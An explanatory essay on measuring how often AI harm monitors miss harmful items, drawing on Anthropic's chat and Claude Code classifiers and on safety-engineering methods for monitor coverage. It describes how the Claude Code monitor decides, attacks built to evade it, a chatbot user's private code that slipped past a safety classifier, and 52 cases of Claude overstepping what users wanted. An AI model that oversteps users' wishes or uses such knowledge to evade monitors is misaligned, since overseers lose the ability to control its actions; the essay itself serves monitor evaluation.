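# Estimating the miss rate of AI harm monitors when harm has no fixed definition

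## What a harm monitor is and what its miss rate measures

A harm monitor is software that inspects items passing through an AI service and either flags each one or lets it pass. An item may be a conversation with a chatbot, or a command that an AI agent (a model that acts on a computer as well as writing replies) is about to run. The monitor is often an AI model too. A company that relies on a monitor needs to know its miss rate, which is the share of all harmful items that the monitor let pass. This rate is hard to measure because nobody has a full count of the harmful items.

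### Two monitors in use

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, runs monitors of both kinds. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the ones on its chat service. These are Claude models, which the company calls classifiers, that run alongside the conversation. Each is set up to detect a specific type of policy violation. If a classifier detects what looks like an attempt to generate spam or malware, the system can steer the reply by adding instructions to Claude's prompt. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the reply. Staff also investigate patterns of violations and may warn the user or close the account.

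The agent monitor is a classifier that approves or blocks actions by Claude Code, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's machine. Claude Code used to ask users by default to approve such actions, and they approved nearly all of them, probably often without reading the requests. In "auto mode", the classifier decides instead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive rationale cannot sway its decision. It applies more than twenty rules against actions such as mass-deleting cloud storage, sending internal data outside the company or disabling logs. If it flags a command, the command does not run and the agent is told to find a safer path. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, a human decides. Anthropic's *Auto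 mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most individual and team plans would run in auto mode from August 2026.

File reads and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier and are allowed automatically, on the reasoning that reads change nothing and a programmer can review the edits later. If one of those edits were harmful, the system as a whole would have missed it, but the miss would not count in the classifier's own score.

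### A speed limit and a private code

Aircraft carry monitors as well. The US Code of Federal Regulations requires turbine-powered airplanes to have a device that sounds a warning whenever speed exceeds the maximum operating speed by more than 6 knots (there is an equivalent limit for Mach number). The code's *Aural speed warning device* rule prohibits operating a transport category airplane in air commerce without one. The device can break, and ice can block the airspeed sensor, but the condition it detects is defined by a number, and an airplane can meet it only by flying too fast. This is a large part of why engineers can quantify a monitor's diagnostic coverage, the share of a component's dangerous failure rate that the monitor detects.

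*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from Ash, a mental-health chatbot. A user had explained a private code to Ash in which shapes and symbols stood for things like suicidal thoughts, and colors for the level of risk, with red meaning "about to do it". Later the user wrote only in the code. The same messages would be harmless in almost any other conversation, and Ash's safety classifier did not respond to them because none mentioned suicide or self-harm.

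Semantic harm depends on what a text or action means in context, rather than on a measurable quantity crossing a limit. Reviewers have to read the earlier conversation and judge whether something is harmful. Because harm has no fixed definition, they base that judgment on a set of written rules called the harm policy.

### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Suppose for now that every item really is either harmful or harmless. The monitor either flags or passes each item, so there are four possible outcomes: a harmful item caught, a harmful item missed, a false alarm on a harmless item, and a harmless item passed.

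Take an imaginary chat service with 10 million conversations a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. That fraction is the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful, and it works out at 1,000 harmful conversations a day. The service's monitor catches 90% of them. The miss rate, the share of all harmful items that the monitor lets pass, is therefore 10%. (Statisticians call it the false-negative rate, and call the other 90% recall.) The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags, here 0.1%. A day's traffic then divides like this:

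| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 9,989,001 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 10,899 | 9,989,101 | 10,000,000 |

Even with a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, false alarms outnumber real catches by eleven to one because there is so much harmless traffic. At a rate of 1%, there would be about 100,000 false alarms a day. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues score their classifiers on how much harm they catch at low false alarm rates, because that determines whether a company can use a classifier in production.

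Lowering a monitor's false alarm rate usually raises its miss rate, and vice versa. The Claude Code monitor uses a quick filter, tuned to err toward blocking, followed by a slower model that rechecks whatever the filter flagged. In Anthropic's tests, the filter alone had an 8.5% false alarm rate on real traffic and missed 6.6% of a set of real dangerous actions. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion, but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as consent. What counts as consent is again a question of meaning.

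A miss rate also depends on the set of harms tested as much as on the monitor. That 17% came from 52 actions in which Claude had overstepped what a user wanted. On 1,000 artificial attempts to smuggle data out, the same two stages missed 5.7%. Anthropic published later tests of an improved version in August 2026. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, that version blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, so it missed 11%. It missed 7% of a set of attacks that the safety firm Apollo Research had built to defeat it, and Anthropic warns that the 7% "should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic". The warning applies about equally well to the other artificial sets, because none of them reproduces the mixture of harms that users and agents actually generate.

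### Why a tiny elusion rate proves little

People easily mistake the elusion rate for the miss rate. A monitor's elusion rate is the share of passed items that are harmful. In the example, it is 100 out of 9,989,101, or about 1 in 100,000. The measure comes from litigation, where a party must search its files for relevant documents and hand them over. Lawyers often check such a search by reading a random sample of the documents it did not select. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a paper on when to end these searches, defines elusion as the proportion of relevant documents in the unreviewed population.

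So the company could truthfully announce that 99.999% of the conversations its monitor passes are harmless, even though one harmful conversation in ten gets through. If the monitor were switched off, all 1,000 harmful conversations would pass and the miss rate would be 100%, but 99.99% of passed conversations would still be harmless.

The algebra is short. Write $\pi$ for the base rate, $m$ for the miss rate, $f$ for the false alarm rate and $e$ for the elusion rate. Then

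$$e = \frac{\pi m}{\pi m + (1-\pi)(1-f)} \approx \pi m$$

where the approximation holds if $\pi$ and $f$ are both small. The elusion rate is roughly the miss rate multiplied by the base rate, and when harm is rare that product is tiny however bad the monitor is. Going the other way, from elusion to miss rate, means dividing by a base rate that the evaluator does not know. What an evaluator can do is estimate the number of missed items from a sample of passed traffic, count the real harm among the flagged items, and divide the first by the sum of the two: 100 / (100 + 900). The result is very sensitive to the first number. If the true elusion rate were 2 in 100,000 instead of 1, with the same 900 catches, the miss rate would be 18%, and a random thousand passed conversations would almost certainly contain no harm in either case.

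A patent lawsuit in Illinois shows the gap with real documents. Favro, the special master appointed by the court to settle disputes over evidence, ruled on the searches in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute Re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* (2023). One company had handed over 54 emails after a round of keyword searches. It then read 2,397 of the documents the searches had not returned and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. Favro applied that rate to all 662,502 unreturned documents and got about 530 missed documents, roughly ten times what the company had produced in that round. Two hits are too few for a precise count (anything from under a hundred to about two thousand would fit), but one extra search term had meanwhile turned up 28 more documents, all relevant and none in the sample. Favro called the 0.08% potentially misleading and ordered the company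 to review the results of another search.

The audit of Ash allows the same comparison for a harm monitor. Stamatis and colleagues used a separate language model to screen 20,000 random sessions for signs of suicide or self-harm risk, and it flagged 800. Ash's safety classifier had already caught 456 of those. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed 80 as real. Those 80 misses are about 0.4% of the sessions the classifier passed, and about 15% of the at-risk sessions if all 456 catches were real.

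They probably were not. In a blind review of 600 sessions drawn at random from the same 20,000, clinicians found 6 at-risk ones, which would put the total near 200 and the classifier's miss rate near 40%. Six sessions is a thin basis for that figure, though the direction of the correction seems right. (Most of these users still got help: in 77 of the 80 sessions the chatbot itself offered crisis resources, so the classifier's misses were rarely misses for the whole system.)

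The name of a published rate does not always reveal its denominator. Stamatis and colleagues report an upper bound of 0.50% on Ash's "false-negative rate" for the whole system, chatbot and classifier together. That bound, 3 divided by 600, is a share of all conversations rather than of at-risk conversations. The same review found no failures in six at-risk conversations, and the paper's interval for six successes out of six allows a true failure rate as high as 46% among such conversations.

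### Why the real numbers are hard to get

In the imaginary service every cell of the table was known. For a real one, four difficulties stand in the way:

- Harm is rare: Cunningham and colleagues assume that harmful inputs are a "negligible fraction" of production traffic, so random samples of it contain hardly any.
- Labels are uncertain: Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, call it a "convenient fiction" that every document simply is or is not relevant, and reviewers disagree about harm in much the same way.
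- Attackers adapt: Cunningham and colleagues tested on prompts from people who were attacking other systems, and they caution that their detectors might do worse against someone attacking them directly.
- No complete list of harms exists: besides its classifiers for specific violations, Anthropic employs investigators to look for patterns of misuse that its existing detection might miss.

All four are worse because misses go unnoticed. A false alarm is usually discovered when a user complains or a reviewer opens the case and finds nothing wrong. After a miss, the conversation ends like any other and nobody reviews it. Even the 52 dangerous actions behind Anthropic's 17% figure came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set could not include an action that neither the monitor nor any person noticed.

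People who see only what a search has found tend to overestimate how much of the relevant material it has found. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 experiment in which David Blair and M. E. Maron had lawyers and paralegals search documents about a train accident. For each of 51 topics, the searchers continued until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average, they had found 20%. Of the documents they retrieved, 79% were relevant, so the results looked good to them.

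## How engineers argue the coverage of monitors on physical quantities

Engineers who certify monitors for cars, aircraft and reactors also can't measure the miss rate directly. A component that fails dangerously once in ten million hours fails too rarely in bench tests for anyone to count the failures its monitor misses. So engineers list the ways the component can fail, and estimate how often each failure happens and what fraction of each the monitor detects. From these they calculate the diagnostic coverage, which is the fraction of all dangerous failures that the monitor detects. The miss rate for dangerous failures is one minus the coverage.

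### From a hazard to a list of failure modes

In Compliance's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics According to ISO* (2016) applies the method to electric power steering, in which a motor adds to the driver's effort. The article follows ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. The analyst starts from what the system should do and considers what it could do instead. The steering has three states (assisting left, assisting right, off), and each wrong or missing change between them is a possible malfunction. Merging the overlapping malfunctions leaves four hazards, one of which is that the motor turns the wheel when the driver did not ask for it.

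The analyst then restates the hazard as an invariant, a condition on measurable quantities that must always hold. Here the invariant could be that the motor current stays within a fixed margin of the current the controller commanded. A processor can check this many times a second without any information about what the driver wants. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, describes the first job of a safety system as detecting a "predefined process demand". The demand is predefined because engineers fix the threshold before the system runs.

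Next the analyst works backwards from the hazard to the parts that could cause it, usually with a fault tree, a diagram that joins events with ANDs and ORs. Any block of the system can go wrong because of a fault inside it or a bad input from the block before, so the analyst keeps moving upstream until only individual components remain. Each component has failure modes, the distinct ways it can fail, and the analyst uses historical data to assign each mode a rate. The rates are so low that engineers count them in failures per billion hours.

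The chip that drives the steering motor, for example, can fail by letting through too much current. In Compliance gives the rate of this failure as 28 per billion hours. The monitor checks whether the current is plausible and, if it is not, opens a relay to cut the power. ISO 26262 has tables of the coverage engineers can assume for common techniques, and the article uses 90% for this one. That leaves 2.8 undetected failures per billion hours.

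The other 25.2 are harmless only while the monitor works. If the relay's contacts have already welded shut, nobody notices until the chip fails and the monitor cannot cut the power. Engineers call this a latent fault, and the steering system tests the relay at every start-up to catch it.

### Diagnostic coverage and a worked example

The measure comes from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and Schneider Electric's *diagnostic coverage*, a glossary entry, expresses it as a ratio of two failure rates. If failure mode $i$ has rate $\lambda_i$ and the monitor detects a share $c_i$ of it, then

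$$\text{diagnostic coverage} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i c_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

An imaginary torque sensor, which measures how hard the driver is turning the steering wheel, has 100 dangerous failures per billion hours. In 40 of them the reading sticks at the top of its range, in 40 it sticks at the bottom, and in 20 it drifts slowly from the true value. The monitor is a range check, which flags any reading that a driver's hands could not produce. It catches 99% of the stuck readings but only 60% of the drifts, because a drifting reading can stay plausible for a long time.

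| Failure mode | Failures per billion hours | Share detected | Detected | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck high | 40 | 99% | 39.6 | 0.4 |
| Stuck low | 40 | 99% | 39.6 | 0.4 |
| Drift | 20 | 60% | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| Total | 100 | 91.2% | 91.2 | 8.8 |

IEC 61508 grades monitoring techniques as low (60% coverage), medium (90%) or high (99%). Engineers treat each figure as the lower limit of a band, so the range check, with 91.2% coverage, counts as medium.

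ISO 26262 sets its targets by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), a grade from A to D that rises with the risk the hazard poses. Ansys' *FMEDA and Diagnostic Coverage Metrics*, the manual for a program engineers use to fill in tables like this one, lists the single-point fault targets as 90% for ASIL B, 97% for ASIL C and 99% for ASIL D. The torque sensor would meet the target for B. The monitor would have to catch 89% of drifts for the sensor to meet the target for C, and 99% for D.

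Those targets apply to the single-point fault metric, which differs slightly from diagnostic coverage. It is the share of all failures in safety-related parts, including harmless ones, that do not lead directly to the hazard. If the sensor also had 100 harmless failures per billion hours, its diagnostic coverage would still be 91.2%, but the metric would rise to 95.6%. As with elusion, a large harmless population makes the percentage look better. ISO 26262 limits this problem by also setting an absolute target. At ASIL D, random hardware failures should cause the hazard fewer than 10 times per billion hours, and this sensor alone would account for 8.8 of those.

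Now suppose the sensor can also fail in a way nobody listed. Sometimes it freezes at its last reading, which was normal, so the range check never flags it. If that happens 10 times per billion hours, the true coverage is 91.2 / 110, or 82.9%, while the engineer's table still shows 91.2%. The undetected rate rises from 8.8 to 18.8 failures per billion hours. Even if the range check caught every listed failure, coverage could not rise above 100 / 110, or 90.9%.

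The failure rates act as weights, so the same monitor can have very different coverage on different sensors. If 80 of the 100 listed failures were drifts, the range check would cover only 67.8%. The Claude Code monitor's miss rate depended on the mixture in the same way. Hardware engineers can look up the mixture of failures in a handbook, though In Compliance warns that the available data vary widely.

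### Checking the detection shares by fault injection

Engineers also need evidence for the detection shares, which they can get by causing the faults themselves. They connect the torque sensor's wire to the supply voltage, then to ground, then add an offset that grows slowly, and record each time whether the monitor reacts. If it reacts to all of 300 injected faults of one mode, they can be 95% confident that it catches at least 99% of that mode, because a monitor that catches less than 99% would have less than a 5% chance ($0.99^{300}$) of catching all 300. This assumes that the injected faults resemble natural ones, but a real drift may be slower than the one the engineers had time to simulate.

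Fault injection does not help engineers estimate how often each fault occurs or find faults missing from their list. An engineer who had never thought of a frozen sensor reading would not inject one, so a range check would pass every test even though it cannot detect a reading frozen within the normal range.

Another gap is that all of this arithmetic concerns hardware that breaks at random. A programming error is present from the first day and causes a failure every time the inputs that trigger it occur, so a rate per billion hours does not describe it well. In Compliance therefore calls a fault tree with numbers in it "a structured record of the analyst's best understanding" and says it is not a proof of safety.

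### A simple monitor around a complex function

Engineers often put something simpler around software that nobody can fully verify. In run-time assurance, a simple monitor checks the inputs and outputs of a complex function and switches control to a simple backup when they threaten a safety condition. For example, a neural network might steer an aircraft along a taxiway while the monitor checks only the distance from the centreline. The backup, if it takes over, brakes the aircraft to a stop.

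*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) explains how this helps certifiers. Civil aviation grades the rigour of development from level A, the strictest, down to E. If a function as a whole must meet level A, developers can build the monitor, the switch and the backup to level A and the complex function only to level C. They then do most of the expensive verification on the parts small enough to verify.

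The monitor has to detect every failure of the complex function under all operating conditions, and no failure of that function may disable the monitor. Engineers can probably meet the second requirement by isolating the monitor from the function. Fenn and colleagues find it unclear whether anyone can meet the first when the complex function is machine-learned, or even whether such a function can reach level C. One difficulty is that many monitors for unfamiliar inputs are themselves machine-learned, so developers have two components they cannot verify.

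Developers can also lose the benefit through small design choices. If they feed the monitor inputs that the complex function has already cleaned up, for instance, the cleaning software must meet level A too, because an error in it could give both the monitor and the complex function bad inputs.

### Why two failure rates cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose that two software channels can each shut down a reactor, and that each fails on one demand in a thousand (a demand is an occasion when the reactor needs shutting down). Multiplying the two rates gives the correct rate at which both fail together, one demand in a million, only if the failures are independent.

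They usually are not, because some demands are harder than others. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, set out the correction. Let $\theta_A(x)$ be the chance that channel A fails on a particular demand $x$, taken over all the programs its developers might have written, and let $\theta_B(x)$ be the same for channel B. Averaged over all demands, these give the ordinary failure probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$. Even if the two teams work separately, so that the failures are independent on any one demand, the chance that both fail on a random demand is the average of the product:

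$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A\theta_B] = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive when demands that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each channel fails on 10% of those and none of the rest. Each channel then fails on one demand in 1,000, as before, but both fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of demands, or one in 10,000. Multiplying the two channels' failure rates gives one in a million, which is too low by a factor of 100. Covariance makes up almost all of the true figure. The formula applies to any two checks on the same item, including two AI classifiers.

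*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) summarizes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but several failed on the same input much more often than independence predicts. They rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

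Engineers have no realistic hope of measuring the covariance for a given pair of very reliable channels and adding it in. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together once in 10 billion hours. If the real rate were once in 10 million hours, a thousand times higher, a hundred years of testing would still most likely show no coincident failure, and the testers might take that as evidence of independence.

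### Multiplying by the chance of imperfection

Littlewood and Rushby can multiply probabilities again because they ask whether one of the channels has any design faults, rather than how often it fails. They had in mind systems like the one at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its primary protection system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that the code was free of faults, so the system was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and an engineer might reasonably argue that a channel like that has no design faults.

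Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. As before, $p_A$ is the probability that A fails on a random demand. But $p_B$ now means the probability that B is imperfect, that is, that there is any demand at all on which it would fail. The system fails only if both channels do. The derivation takes three steps:

1. If B is perfect, the system cannot fail. All the risk therefore lies in the cases where A fails and B is imperfect.
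2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does. Then $P(\text{system fails}) \le P(\text{A fails and B is imperfect})$.
3. B's imperfection is a fact about B as a whole, settled before the demand arrives. For someone who already knows $p_A$, it carries no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The two events are therefore independent, and

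$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

Hard demands no longer invalidate the multiplication, because whether B is imperfect does not vary from one demand to the next. The drawback is that the second step is pessimistic, since an imperfect B would probably still catch many of A's failures.

Nobody knows $p_A$ or $p_B$ exactly, and an assessor's doubts about one can be correlated with doubts about the other. If A fails in testing because its developers misread the requirements, B's developers may have misread them too. Littlewood and Rushby suggest assigning a probability $C$ to the existence of any such shared cause and assuming that, if one exists, the system is certain to fail. The bound becomes roughly $C + p_A p_B$. Their illustrative values are 1 in 100,000 for $C$, 1 in 1,000 for $p_A$ and 1 in 100 for $p_B$, which give a bound of about 2 in 100,000. Half of that is $C$, so better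 channels could at most halve the bound.

The same reasoning applies to a monitor guarding a function that runs continuously, with a failure rate in place of $p_A$. A monitor with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect cuts the bound on the rate of unguarded failures by a factor of 1,000, except for failures in sensors or other parts that the monitor shares with the function. False alarms need a separate claim because only the monitor can cause them.

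A single failure of B in testing disproves the claim that B is perfect. Then $p_B = 1$, and the bound is no lower than it would be without B. The same applies to any monitor with a known miss, however rare its misses are. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*, relax the requirement slightly by allowing B to be "quasi-perfect", with a failure probability below some tiny number $\varepsilon$. The bound becomes $\varepsilon(1-p_B) + p_A p_B$, where $p_B$ is now the chance that B is not even quasi-perfect. For a reactor expected to face 100 demands in its lifetime, they suggest an $\varepsilon$ of about 1 in 10,000, which gives a 99% chance of no failure over that lifetime.

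None of this justifies a coverage claim for a machine-learned monitor. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) doubt that a possibly perfect learned model exists for any real-world application, because people find failures in learned models too easily. A learned component can be channel A in this scheme, but it is hard to see how one could be channel B.

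### Perfect monitors on the wrong condition

A "perfect" monitor in this argument is one that checks its stated condition perfectly, but that condition can be a poor stand-in for the danger. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, the pilots of an Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when a monitor detected roll rates above 40 degrees per second. Its designers had considered such readings physically implausible and treated them as a sign that a data bus had failed, so the system reset the bus, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank. The aircraft really was rolling that fast. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor did what its specification required.

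An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in 2005 had the opposite problem. Two engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling fuel transfers could not send its commands. An independent monitor checked for low fuel, but the warning system suppressed its warnings unless both fuel-control computers had failed, probably to prevent false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, because the distribution goes wrong hours earlier and monitoring it seems unlikely to set off false alarms.

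In both cases the quantities were easy to measure, but the engineers still chose poor conditions to monitor. How well a condition tracks a danger varies between situations, so even for speeds and fuel levels, engineers have to treat it as a question of reliability, which no proof about the monitor's code can settle.

### How little testing can show

Aviation rules require catastrophic failures of a flight-critical function to occur less than about once in a billion hours. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million hours. If system failures can cause a catastrophe in a hundred different ways, each can occur only about once in a billion hours for the fleet to have a fair chance of avoiding them all.

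Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to confirm a very low failure rate by testing. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, or an average of one failure in 10 billion hours. With ten copies running continuously, the expected wait for the first failure is about 114,000 years. With 10,000 copies it is about 114 years, and a single failure would still be a very weak basis for an estimate.

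A long run without failures is worth less than most people would guess. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a program that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. Assume that it fails at some constant but unknown rate, and that the observer starts out with no opinion about what the rate is. The chance that it survives another $t$ hours is then

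$$P(\text{no failure for } t \text{ more hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

Setting $t = t_0$ gives one half, so a program that has run for a thousand hours without a failure has an even chance of failing within the next thousand. For 99% confidence in the next thousand hours, it would need to have run for 99,000 hours without a failure. An observer who starts with a strong belief that the program is reliable can reach that confidence with fewer hours, but then most of the confidence comes from the belief and very little from the test.

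Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stood by their main conclusion twenty years later. They also said that, contrary to a common misreading, they had never proposed a fixed limit on what anyone can claim. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and cheaper computing had moved it by making very long simulated tests affordable. Once the tests are long enough, other doubts matter more, such as whether the procedure that judges each output can be trusted. They also complained that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

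### Hazards in which nothing breaks

Hazards can also arise without a fault. A working camera can fail to pick out a pedestrian in a dark coat even when the software runs as its developers intended. The car industry has a separate standard for such hazards, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". Bensalem and colleagues say it covers hazards caused by limited performance or by an incomplete or improper specification.

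ISO 21448 classifies driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers can address known hazardous scenarios by redesigning the system or restricting where it operates. They look for unknown ones through road trials and simulation, and can then address those they find in the same way. Under the standard, developers must argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low, but they need not find every hazardous scenario.

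This is a concession, since a failure-mode table can't list a scenario nobody has thought of. *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (Ladkin, 2011) describes a precedent in IEC 61508, which replaced an older approach in which engineers tried to find and fix everything that could go dangerously wrong, a task that had come to seem endless. Under the newer approach, they estimated the risk and reduced it until it was acceptable. For unknown scenarios, though, the estimate has to come largely from distance driven without a new surprise, and that evidence accumulates about as slowly as failure-free hours do.

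### The five premises

A coverage figure like the torque sensor's 91.2%, together with the claim that a simple monitor makes a complex function safe, depends on five premises, all of them open to question for semantic harm:

1. There is a measurable condition that stands in for the danger. Flight 903 shows what happens when the condition is measurable but stands in for the danger badly.
2. The list of failure modes is closed, and the rate of each mode is known. An omission lowers the true coverage without changing the calculated one.
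3. Engineers can inject the faults. Besides supplying test cases on demand, this spares them any argument about labels: someone who has just grounded a wire knows for certain that there is a fault for the monitor to detect.
4. The causes of failure do not try to evade the monitor. Corrosion does not favour drift over stuck readings because the range check is weak on drift. If an adversary could choose how the torque sensor failed, the average over failure modes would no longer matter and the worst mode would set the coverage: 60% on the original list, and zero once the adversary discovered the frozen reading. Safety engineers often leave deliberate attacks to security specialists. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, whose contributors include engineers from Airbus, Renault and Thales, put cybersecurity outside their scope.
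5. The monitor is simple enough to verify. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, warn that formal verification is tractable only if the designers planned for it, so simplicity has to be a requirement from the start. A range check is a comparison with two numbers, and an engineer can prove that the code performs it correctly for every possible reading.

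## Deciding what counts as a missed harm

Unlike an engineer injecting faults, the evaluator of a harm monitor has to define "harmful" before counting misses. The evaluator must choose a harm policy and a version of it, pick a unit to count (a message, a conversation, an account or a campaign), and decide whether a serious miss counts for more than a trivial one. These choices can change the miss rate severalfold even when the monitor stays the same.

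### A policy in place of a definition

AI companies already have written rules about what people may do with their models. For example, Anthropic's Usage Policy guides its enforcement. These rules may not match everyday ideas of harm. A question about moving savings into shares is harmless on most services, but it breaks the rules of a bank that forbids its chatbot to give financial advice. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) tests monitors on policies of this kind, which can contradict the lists of harms that the monitors learned in training. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* describes two models that OpenAI trained to label content under whatever policy the user provides.

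When an evaluator labels harm using a written policy, other people can reproduce the labels. "Harmful" then means "against this rule in this document", and two reviewers with the same document can check each other's work, though they will still disagree about many items.

Whether an answer is labeled harmful can depend heavily on how the definition of harm is worded. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, compared five benchmarks that measure how readily chatbots give harmful answers. All five take their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies. Khan and Hadfield-Menell collected answers from 13 models and had each benchmark's scorer (a judge model with its own instructions) grade the same answers. On one set of prompts, the scorer with the broadest definition of "unsafe", which covers almost any answer, labeled 97% of answers unsafe.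 The scorer with the narrowest definition, which requires specific harmful details, labeled 12% unsafe. The other three scorers labeled 29%, 35% and 45% unsafe.

These benchmarks test chatbots rather than monitors, but an evaluator could use the same scorers to label a monitor's traffic. If a monitor flagged exactly the 12% of answers that the strict scorer labeled unsafe, its miss rate under that scorer would be zero. Under the scorer that labeled 97% unsafe, its miss rate would be about 88%, assuming that the 97% included all the flagged answers.

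Policies also change. When OpenAI tested its policy-reading models on a dataset from 2022, it used its own internal policies and had to adapt one of them because of a later change. If a company bans something in June and a reviewer in October applies the new rule to conversations from March, the monitor will seem to have missed items that it correctly passed at the time. To find out whether a monitor has improved, an evaluator should label conversations from both periods under the same version of the policy and publish that version's date with the result.

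Some policies define harm as a score above a cut-off. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 monitors on 79,331 prompts, most of which had toxicity scores between 0 and 1. They counted a scored prompt as harmful if it was above 0.5, then repeated the analysis with other cut-offs. Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered the miss rate of Alibaba's Qwen Guard from 29% to 8%, even though the monitor's outputs were identical. The number of prompts counted as harmful fell from 71,852 to 19,372, and those no longer counted were milder ones, which Qwen Guard let through more often.

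The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a flag. Qwen Guard can label a prompt "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". At the 0.5 cut-off, it missed 16% of harmful prompts if "controversial" counted as a flag and 53% if "controversial" counted as a pass.

### Messages, conversations, accounts and campaigns

Companies count harm in different units. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor at Anthropic that assesses conversations. An older Anthropic page, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, describes tracking the users and customers who break the company's rules. A campaign can be larger than a single conversation, user or customer. Zhang and colleagues mention that Anthropic disrupted a group of suspected state-sponsored hackers who had used Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organizations.

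In a hypothetical week of logs, ten accounts send 100 harmful messages. The evaluator counts an account as caught if the monitor flags at least one of its harmful messages.

| | Accounts | Harmful messages | Messages missed | Accounts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One spammer | 1 | 82 | 2 | 0 |
| Users with one of two messages flagged | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Users with neither message flagged | 6 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
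| Total | 10 | 100 | 17 | 6 |

The miss rate is 17% by message and 60% by account. The two rates differ because the spammer sent most of the messages but is only one of the ten accounts. If the six unflagged accounts all belong to one gang running a single fraud, there are five offenders and the monitor missed one, so the miss rate by offender is 20%.

Counting by account can also make a monitor look much better. Suppose each account sends ten harmful messages and the monitor catches each message with probability one half. If the misses are independent, only about one account in 1,024 gets all ten messages past the monitor, so a 50% miss rate by message becomes 0.1% by account. But misses within an account are probably far from independent. A user who writes in a private code, as the Ash user did, may get every message through for the same reason. If half the accounts used such a code and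 the monitor caught everything from the rest, the miss rate would be 50% by either count.

False alarms add up too. If each harmless message has a 0.1% chance of being flagged, an account that sends 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of at least one flag, again assuming independence. A company that takes action against accounts will therefore usually want several flags, or one serious one, before acting, and the evaluator should use the same rule to decide which accounts count as caught.

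Whether to count missed harms by reply or by account depends on how the harm happens. A single reply with instructions for a weapon is enough to do damage, so flagging the account a week later helps little. Spam does harm mostly through volume, so flagging the account early prevents most of it.

### Weighting misses by severity

An unweighted miss rate treats a missed insult and a missed bomb plot as equal. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) includes the severity of the possible harm in what a safety test should measure. One way to include it in a miss rate is to give each harmful item $i$ a weight $w_i$:

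$$\text{weighted miss rate} = \frac{\sum_{i\ \text{missed}} w_i}{\sum_{i\ \text{harmful}} w_i}$$

If each of the gang's twelve messages in the imaginary logs counts twenty times as much as any other, the total weight is 88 + 240 = 328. The monitor missed 5 + 240 = 245 of that, so the miss rate by message rises from 17% to 75%.

A weight of twenty is hard to defend over five or a hundred. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* grades incidents on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, in each of 13 categories, but ordering the levels doesn't establish how many negligible harms equal a catastrophic one. Heavy weights also make the estimate noisier, because it then depends on a few items.

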